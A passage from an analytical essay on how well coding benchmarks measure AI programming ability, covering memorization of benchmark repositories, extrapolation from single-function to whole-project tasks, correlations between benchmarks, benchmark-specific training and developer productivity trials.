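| Reword the issue | The complaint about downloads starts with "90s works, but 1m30s doesn't" | The issue's text |
| Rename the project's files, classes, functions and variables | `parse_duration` becomes `read_interval` | Names and locations |
| Reorder the definitions in a file | The parser moves below the function that used to follow it | The file's layout |
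| Rewrite the code near the fix | A regular expression replaces the line that cuts off the last letter | The code's wording |

For the renaming, a translation program between the model and the real repository shows the model invented names and converts its commands back to the real ones. The renaming is consistent, so if `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, "Query" becomes "Ledger" in other names too. Reordering and rewriting change the actual files. Chen and colleagues kept a changed version only if the tests that had passed still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. Reviewers also checked 100 examples of each kind of change.

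The researchers ran every task in three differently disguised versions and averaged the results:

| Version of the repository | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Reworded issue | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| New names | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| New order | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Rewritten code | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four changes | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

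A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, fell from 56.7% to 42.3%, the largest drop. But it attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, so its result isn't comparable with the others.

Renaming caused most of the drop in performance, and much of the effect came from making the right code harder to find. With all four changes applied, GPT-5.4-mini took 76% more actions per task and DeepSeek-v4-Flash took 116% more. Over 80% of the extra actions were used to explore the repository. In one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

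A function-level task tells the model where to edit, so renaming might lower its score less there. Rewriting the code near the fix tests function-level memory more closely, and it lowered scores by only 1.2 to 2.8 points. But that change disguised the faulty code, and a model could still remember the fix. In a removed-function task, a model that remembers the function has the whole answer, so memory could have a larger effect.

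### Memory or meaningful names?

Renaming also removes information that would help even without any memory of the code. A programmer who had never seen Django could guess what `QuerySet` is for, but would learn little from `LedgerSuite`. Some of the drop in performance might therefore occur even in a repository the model had never seen.

Chen and colleagues checked this with 110 tasks from after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports the memory explanation, but not conclusively. If the disguise had reduced success by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved four or five fewer tasks, a difference that chance could hide. The number of actions is better evidence, since it rose by only 8% on the new tasks.

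Stronger models may depend less on familiar names. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (Chen, Lao and colleagues, 2026) replaced file paths with meaningless codes in 193 SWE-bench tasks and let agents search and read the files. GPT-4.1-mini's first choice was a correct file in 142 tasks with the real paths and 92 with the codes. The much newer GPT-6.1 Sol got 188 right with either set of paths. It therefore didn't need familiar paths, but it could still have recognised the project from memory, because the code inside the files kept its original names.

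The same study shows that models can reach similar scores in different ways. The researchers trained two copies of a small model to rank files by how likely they were to need changing. One copy saw each file's path and first 50 lines, and the other saw only the path. With the real paths, the first copy put a correct file first in 57.0% of tasks and the second in 55.7%. With meaningless paths, the scores fell to 39.7% and 0.3%.

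### What the remedies cost

The simplest way to keep memory from helping is to use functions written after the model's training. But such a benchmark goes out of date with every new model, and each new set of functions tends to be small. For a score of 17% on 110 tasks, the margin of error is about 7 points. New functions can also be adaptations of old public code. A low score on new tasks also doesn't measure how much memory helped on the old ones. GPT-5.4-mini scored 30 points lower on the newer tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, but disguising the Verified repositories lowered its score by only 11, so the new tasks are probably harder as well.

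Private repositories keep the answers out of most training data, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks for faults. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks in February 2026 because models seemed to remember much less of them, but later withdrew the recommendation after finding that about 30% were broken. If those tasks had been private, OpenAI might never have found the faults. OpenAI also recommends that experts write tasks privately, that anyone who publishes a dataset protect it with a password, and that benchmark files include canary strings, unique pieces of text that help laboratories find the files and leave them out of training. All of these measures take money or other people's cooperation.

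Disguising a repository keeps the old tasks usable, but it increases token use. DeepSeek-v4-Flash read about 3.7 million tokens per task instead of 1.0 million. The method also needs a good test suite to confirm that the code's behaviour hasn't changed. Designers have to make a new version for each evaluation, because models could learn a published one.

Artificial faults, such as those in Breakpoint, are new, but repairing them restores the original public code, so they offer less protection against memorization than they seem to. A model that has memorized `total +=` in the parser can correct `total =` from memory. Artificial faults may also be unlike the ones developers make, which weakens Likeness.

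A designer could instead reject answers that are too close to the original. The overlap filter in Zhong and colleagues' editing study removed 27% of the working functions written by Qwen3.5 and 36% of those written by Haiku 4.5. Many of these may not have been copied from memory, since some functions can sensibly be written in only a few ways. If the filter were used for scoring, it would fail a model for writing the obvious solution and could still pass one that recalled the original and reworded it.

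### When remembering counts as ability

An experienced Django developer also works partly from memory. They know where the database code is, what the main classes do and which mistakes people tend to make. An employer would pay more for this knowledge, so it would be odd to call it a flaw in a language model.

Whether a memory should count as skill depends on whether it would help with the next task. Knowing how Python splits a string helps almost everywhere. Knowing Django's structure helps with any future change to Django, so it belongs in a measure of how well a model works on Django, but not in a measure of how well it works on a company's private code. Remembering the body of one deleted function helps mainly with restoring that function, which nobody needs because the project already has it. Counting that memory as skill overstates how well the model works, even on Django alone.

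The `edit_only` case is harder to classify. Knowing that Django 4.1 has this parameter is useful, ordinary expertise for anyone who builds a website with that version. In the test, however, the same knowledge is a leaked answer, because the task is set before the parameter existed. A developer at that time would have had to invent it and couldn't have known which name the tests would require.

For a claim about unfamiliar code, one would like to subtract the tasks that a model passed only from memory. If m is the share of tasks whose answers it recalls well enough to pass, its success rate on the others is

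(score − m) / (1 − m)

Before their main experiment, Chen and colleagues had experts reveal each issue to the models piece by piece and check whether the models mentioned details they hadn't yet been given. Every model showed some memory of more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the actual fix or tests for more than 18%. If m is 18%, a model that scores 70% overall has a success rate of 63% on the remaining tasks. If m is 65%, that rate falls to 14%. The 63% figure is more plausible, because remembering a file's name is rarely enough to pass, and because disguising the repositories lowered scores by only 6 to 14 points.

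## Whether success on single functions carries over to other work

The evidence supports a weak version of the premise that a model that edits single functions well will also do other programming work well. Models that are much better at single functions are usually better at larger tasks too. But among good models, function-level scores are a poor guide to which one will finish a large change. Little research connects these scores to how much developers get done.

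### Ten edits in a row

The usual argument is that a large change is a set of function edits, so a model that reliably makes each edit can make the whole change. Suppose a change needs n edits, the model gets each one right with probability p, and success on one edit is independent of success on the others. The chance that the whole change is right is then

pⁿ

A model that gets 95% of single edits right completes about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of changes that require ten edits. At 99% per edit it completes 90%, and at 70% only 3%. Small differences near the top of a function-level benchmark can therefore mean large differences on longer changes, but most benchmarks are too small to detect them. A score of 95% on 109 problems has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the model might complete anywhere from about 40% to 90% of ten-edit changes.

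The formula also leaves out the fact that errors often occur together, because one misunderstanding can spoil several edits. If a model gets 95% of individual edits right and each change needs ten edits, it would get 95% of changes right if its edits in each change were either all right or all wrong, but only 50% if it never made more than one mistake per change.

Edits that are each correct on their own may also not work together. The complaint about downloads required changes to both the duration parser and the settings screen. A model working on them separately could write a parser that accepts only "1h30m" and a settings screen that accepts only "1h 30m", with a space. Each function could pass its own tests, but users would be unable to enter an hour and a half.

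A larger change also requires choosing which functions to edit, whereas a function-level task specifies them in advance. However, an agent working on a large change can run the tests and repair its mistakes. If it catches and fixes four out of five mistakes, its success rate per edit rises from 95% to 99%, and its success rate on a change that needs ten independent edits rises from about 60% to about 90%.

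### Several functions at once

*CoreCodeBench* (Fu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct check of whether success carries over. It tests models on single functions and on groups of functions from the same 12 Python projects. In the development tasks, the model fills in the deleted central part of a function from a written description of what that part did. In a second kind of task, it repairs a planted logical error, and in a third, it fills in the missing code using the project's tests as the specification.

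The larger tasks in *CoreCodeBench* combine functions that call one another, and leave only the signatures of some helper functions. The 2025 version of the paper explains that programmers often have to write several helpers while they write a main function. The larger development tasks contain 3.85 functions on average, so the third column below shows the single-function score raised to the power of 3.85.

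| Model | One function | Expected for several | Actual for several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.3% | 23% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.2% | 22% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.1% | 16% | 15.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 59.0% | 13% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.7% | 12% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 57.4% | 12% | 12.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 52.6% | 8% | 6.8% |

The simple formula does surprisingly well here. It predicts a fall from 68% to 23%, and the actual fall was to 16%. Three of the models are within two points of the prediction, and only GPT-5.2 is far below it. (The true expectation is somewhat higher than the table shows, because the tasks vary in size and the smallest ones raise the average.) Most of the drop therefore comes from needing several successes at once, and a smaller part from difficulties in combining the functions. The models answered in one go, without running any code, so they could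 not correct their mistakes.

Fu and colleagues found that models had some difficulty combining functions. The models wrote functions in the order the prompt listed them, even when it would have made more sense to start with the helpers that the others call.

Faulty problems could also have lowered scores on tasks that involve several functions. Experienced engineers inspected 360 of the single development problems and approved 78.55%. If the faults are spread at random, a group of 3.85 problems has only about a 40% chance of containing none. But on the hardest set of combined tasks, models did about as well on the 48 built entirely from approved problems as on all 91, so faulty descriptions probably don't explain much of the drop.

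Models did far worse at repairing two bugs at once than the formula predicts. Gemini 3 Pro had a pass rate of 79% on the bugs when it saw them separately, so the formula predicts it would solve about 0.79², or 62%, of the two-bug tasks. It and the other eight models solved none. Similarly, in Breakpoint, o4-mini solved no tasks with four faults.

But there were only ten combined bug tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Seed-1.6 all fixed exactly 13.85% of the failing tests. Two other models tied at 15.99%. Models this different would be unlikely to get identical partial scores unless something about the tasks limited what they could fix. It would take a larger set of tasks to show that related bugs are as hard as this result suggests.

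A model that can write a function from a description may still fail to write the same function from its tests. Among the functions that Claude Opus 4.5 completed from either a description or the tests, it completed 68% from both. Given its success rates on the two tasks, the overlap would have been about 48% if the successes were unrelated, and at most about 90%. The two tasks clearly have something in common, since the overlap was well above 48%, but success on one doesn't guarantee success on the other.

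### Features and whole projects

*FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses removed-function tasks on a much larger scale. It runs a project's tests, records which functions each test uses, deletes only those that a single feature needs, and checks that the rest of the project still works. The model has to write the missing feature from a description of its behaviour and its interfaces. In tasks where the rest of the project is still there, the original solution averages 790 lines across 29.2 functions and 15.7 files.

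In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 11.0% of the 200 tasks, and GPT-5.1-Codex solved 12.5%. Opus 4.5 had solved 74.4% of SWE-bench Verified. It could have scored this low on the 200 tasks even if it wrote most individual functions correctly. With an average of 29.2 functions per task, a success rate of about 93% per function would produce a score of about 11%, assuming success on each function is independent.

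That 93% is much higher than the 68% that Opus 4.5 scored on CoreCodeBench's single functions. At 68% per function, the formula predicts that the model would finish about one FeatureBench task in 70,000. The formula fails here partly because an agent can run its code and correct it over hundreds of steps, and partly because CoreCodeBench includes only functions with important logic, while a whole feature also has many trivial ones. Errors probably also cluster. A function-level score therefore doesn't usefully predict success on a large task unless the functions and working conditions are similar.

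The formula leaves out errors that come from inconsistencies between files. The most common error was a NameError, which Python raises when code uses a name that doesn't exist. Zhou and colleagues attribute these errors to models editing one file without checking that it still fits the others. Models also guessed what a component in another file looked like instead of opening the file. Such errors are much rarer in a function-level task because everything outside the function is already in place and consistent.

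On a smaller set of 30 tasks, showing agents the tests raised the number solved from 6 to 19 for GPT-5.1-Codex and from 3 to 18 for Gemini 3 Pro. The agents could therefore write most of the code, but they had trouble knowing exactly what it should do or noticing when it was wrong. Some of the gain may come from code that passes the tests without being correct in general, since the same tests determined the score.

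Newer models do better on these 30 tasks. According to the project's own page, LiberCoders' *FeatureBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 had solved 46.7% of them by May 2026 and GPT-5.5 had solved 26.7%. The older Opus 4.5 had solved 20%. With so few tasks, the 46.7% has a margin of error of 18 points.

Models can now build whole projects from scratch. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an empty folder and a specification, then ran hidden tests on what they produced. The 186 tasks cover 11 programming languages, and the projects that inspired them have a median length of about 7,400 lines. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every test.

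| Model | Whole projects completed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 51.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11.7% |

Ding and colleagues note that earlier benchmarks of this kind reported success rates near zero. Better models explain part of the rise since then, and better tasks probably explain some of the rest. The researchers wrote new tests that check only behaviour visible to a user, and made sure that the specification mentioned everything the tests required. They had Claude Opus 5 review 744 attempts, including some of its own, and found that faulty tasks had turned a success into a failure in only 16 (2.2%).

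Success on E2E-SWE was not strongly related to the size of the codebase a model wrote, although the simple formula predicts more failures in larger codebases. Good specifications and the chance to test and repair can apparently offset much of the effect of size.

Model rankings also change between types of task. Kimi K3 scores only two points below Claude Opus 5 on SWE-Bench Pro V2 and beats GPT-5.6 Sol, but on E2E-SWE it scores 25 points below Opus 5 and 19 below Sol. Someone who chose Kimi K3 for its ability to resolve issues could therefore be disappointed by its performance at writing whole programs.

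Scores for building web applications on Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1* (2026) are higher still, but they can't be compared with Opus 5's 67.7% on E2E-SWE. Claude Fable 5.2 led in November with 93.77%, and the next seven models were within about four points of it. Each score is the share of user workflows, such as signing up or placing an order, that work in an application, averaged over all the applications. According to Berndt and colleagues, the benchmark's 100 applications have 964 workflows in total, or nearly ten each. If the failures were independent, an average of 93.77% would mean that about 54% of the applications worked completely. The true share could be higher, because failures may be concentrated in a few applications.

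### Do the same models do well on different benchmarks?

*EDIT-Bench* reports how its scores correlate with those from SWE-bench, Aider Polyglot and the coding section of Chatbot Arena. Aider Polyglot consists of coding exercises in six languages, and Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes. Correlations range from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a straight line and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

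| Compared with | Shared models | Correlation | 95% interval | Reported p | p from the correlation and number of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider Polyglot | 17 | 0.24 | −0.27 to 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| SWE-bench | 17 | 0.32 | −0.19 to 0.69 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| Chatbot Arena, coding | 30 | 0.11 | −0.26 to 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.56 |

The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two measures were unrelated. For a correlation r among n models, it follows from

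t = r√((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

Two of the three reported p-values don't fit the correlations and numbers of models given with them. A correlation of 0.11 among 30 models is far from significant, so the reported 0.01 must be a mistake or come from some other calculation. None of the three comparisons shows that the benchmarks are related, but the intervals are too wide to show that they are unrelated.

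*EDIT-Bench*'s designers suggest that the correlations are low because their requests come from real users and include highlighted code. A simpler explanation is that the shared models are too similar. Public leaderboards mostly include strong models, and a correlation shrinks when everyone in the comparison is good. If r is the correlation across all models, and a selected group has only k times as much spread in ability, the correlation within the group is

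rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

With r = 0.9 and k = 0.2, this gives 0.38. Two benchmarks could therefore have a correlation of 0.9 across models in general but only 0.38 among the leading ones. Such agreement would be enough to support a claim that coding ability has improved over the years, but would be of little help to someone choosing between the best current models.

Chance errors in the scores weaken correlations further. If half the variation in one benchmark's scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.6 × √0.5, or 0.42.

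CoreCodeBench provides some evidence of a common coding ability. Fu and colleagues correlated models' partial scores on their six kinds of task, and all 15 correlations were positive, with an average of 0.60. At that average, a single common factor can account for about two-thirds of the variation between models. Intelligence tests show the same pattern, in that people who do well on one kind of question tend to do well on others. Scores on single-function and multi-function development tasks correlated at 0.77, which is the best direct support for Extension.

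But all six kinds of task come from the same projects and use similar prompts, so scores on them may be correlated partly because some models are more familiar with those projects or that format. Correlations with outside benchmarks are less consistent. Among 12 models, single-function development scores had a correlation of 0.69 with BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use many software libraries, but −0.04 with a stricter version of HumanEval and −0.07 with SWE-bench. With only 12 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.59 to be significant, and Fu and colleagues calculated 48 correlations, so some could be significant by chance. The SWE-bench result is therefore weak evidence that the two abilities are unrelated, but it doesn't support predicting one from the other.

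How models solve easy tasks may help predict how well they do on harder ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used only transcripts of problems that models had solved, so scores could not distinguish the models. A language model compared pairs of transcripts and judged which model seemed more capable. Across coding, cybersecurity, science and mathematics, these comparisons predicted success on harder problems with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of models from the previous six months.

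That baseline is easy to beat, because new models are usually better than old ones. In coding, the comparisons relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, and the error more than tripled without it. The coding problems came from agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench, not from function-level sets. The study treats ability within each subject as a single quantity, so it can't show that coding ability is one thing. Still, when a function-level benchmark is nearly saturated, reading how models reached their answers could reveal more about them than comparing scores of 97% and 98%.

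### Training for one benchmark

If coding were one general ability, training a model to resolve issues should also make it better at writing functions. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested this with Django, which supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They made 359 test problems from Django's methods (functions that belong to a class). In each, the model had to write a deleted method from its description, fill in the missing second half of a method, or find and repair a damaged one.

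They then took seven public models that other groups had trained on records of agents resolving issues. The table shows the change in percentage points, compared with the model before that training, for the five larger ones:

| Model | SWE-bench | Write a method | Complete a method | Repair a method | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
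| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| R2EGym-32B | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Models that gained 19 to 33 points on SWE-bench barely improved on other tasks, even on single methods from the project that dominates SWE-bench. Including the two smaller models, 18 of the 28 results on other tasks got worse. Some scores fell because models no longer followed the required format. This explains part of OpenHands LM's 33-point drop, but most of the other models followed the format and still didn't improve.

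Writing a deleted method may be a partial exception, since six of the seven models improved at it. The gains are at most 4.7 points, and each could be due to chance. But this task is more like ordinary function-level benchmarks than the others are, so a small real gain is plausible.

Shibaev and colleagues also trained models on each of the three method tasks. Training a 32-billion-parameter model to write methods raised its score on that task by 7 points but lowered its scores on the other two and on LiveCodeBench by 4 to 6 points. Across all their training runs, 13 of 18 results on tasks the model had not been trained on got worse.

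These experiments are a reason for caution about models trained for one benchmark. They are weaker evidence about models with broad training, because narrow practice can raise one score without changing the underlying ability that normally links it to scores on other benchmarks. Similarly, a student who memorises past exam papers may learn little, even though exam results are a good guide to what most students know. Shibaev and colleagues accept that when two models differ greatly in general ability, the better one tends to score higher on most tasks.

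The results also don't test the step that Extension depends on. They show that training on issues does little for work on single methods, but the researchers didn't run the models they had trained on methods on SWE-bench. Training on methods could therefore still help with issues more than training on issues helps with methods.

Even without such training, model rankings can reverse from one task to another. Qwen3-32B scored 23% on SWE-bench, compared with 7% for the older Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They were about equally good at repairing methods, but Qwen3-32B completed only 44% of the half-written ones, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B completed 60%. A developer who used SWE-bench scores to choose a tool for finishing lines as they typed would have chosen the wrong model.

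### Larger benchmarks, equally broad labels

One response to these problems is to test models directly on the large tasks instead of on single functions. This removes the need to extrapolate from one function to many, but it still doesn't measure coding ability as a whole. In November 2026, Berndt and colleagues compared what agent benchmarks are claimed to measure with what they count. They had enough information for eight of the nine benchmarks they took from laboratories' release reports.

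Six of the eight benchmarks use a single measure, usually the share of tasks passed. The other two, FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas, add a second measure based on written criteria, and SWE-Atlas also includes test writing and questions about code. Three benchmarks are labelled "software engineering capability" and another "software development capability", which are much broader than what these measures cover. A pass rate on coding tasks doesn't show whether an agent can work out what users need, design a system or review someone else's code.

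The benchmarks also record little that would help explain a score. Of the seven with public task data, four give the programming language of each task and two give its difficulty. Without these details, it is hard to tell whether a new model is better at everything or only at the easier Python tasks.

The study's evidence that the claims made for benchmarks are too broad is weaker than its evidence on measures. Only DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual come with an explicit statement of what they are meant to measure. One researcher inferred what the other six are meant to measure from how their papers present the tasks, so some of the breadth may come from those inferences. The researchers also didn't check what evidence of validity the benchmarks' designers had collected, and they say they haven't shown any of the benchmarks to be invalid. They plan to test whether scores on different coding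 tasks reflect one underlying ability or several.

### Developers' output

For an employer, success on single functions would carry over most usefully if models with higher scores helped developers finish more work. To test this, researchers have to give developers models with different scores and compare how much work they finish.

*RepoMasterEval* (2024), by Wu, Peng and colleagues, presents a code completion benchmark that hides a piece of code in a real Python or TypeScript project, has a model fill the gap, and runs the project's tests, which the researchers strengthened where necessary. A company used the benchmark for a month while developing its own models, and the paper reports a high correlation between the scores and the models' performance in practice. This is encouraging for function-level tests, because the task is similar. But the evidence comes from one company and one kind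 of tool, and a model that completes code well may still be poor at changing existing code on request.

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers help from one of seven models, or no help, and recorded how quickly they solved problems, including puzzles, data handling and changes to existing code. Models with higher benchmark scores generally made people more productive, but the productivity gains weren't proportional to the gaps in scores. Programmers' preferences poorly predicted which model had helped them. The study supports a link between test scores and output, though the scores came from puzzle sets such as HumanEval, the models are now old, and people worked on short exercises instead of their own projects.

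METR's better-known randomised trial has little bearing on function-level scores. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real issues in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the issues on which they could use AI tools. The developers expected the tools to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed they had saved 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

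The trial shows that a tool can do well on benchmarks without speeding up experts in a codebase they know well. It can't show whether a model with a higher function-level score would have helped them more, because METR compared working with AI to working without it, not one model with another. Most of the developers used Claude Sonnet models, so the scores varied too little to test whether they were related to the developers' speed.

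By February 2026, METR's follow-up suggested a speed-up instead. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and some kept the tasks on which they expected it to help most out of the experiment. The change between the two trials could come from better models, better tools or more practice in using them, and neither trial can separate these causes.
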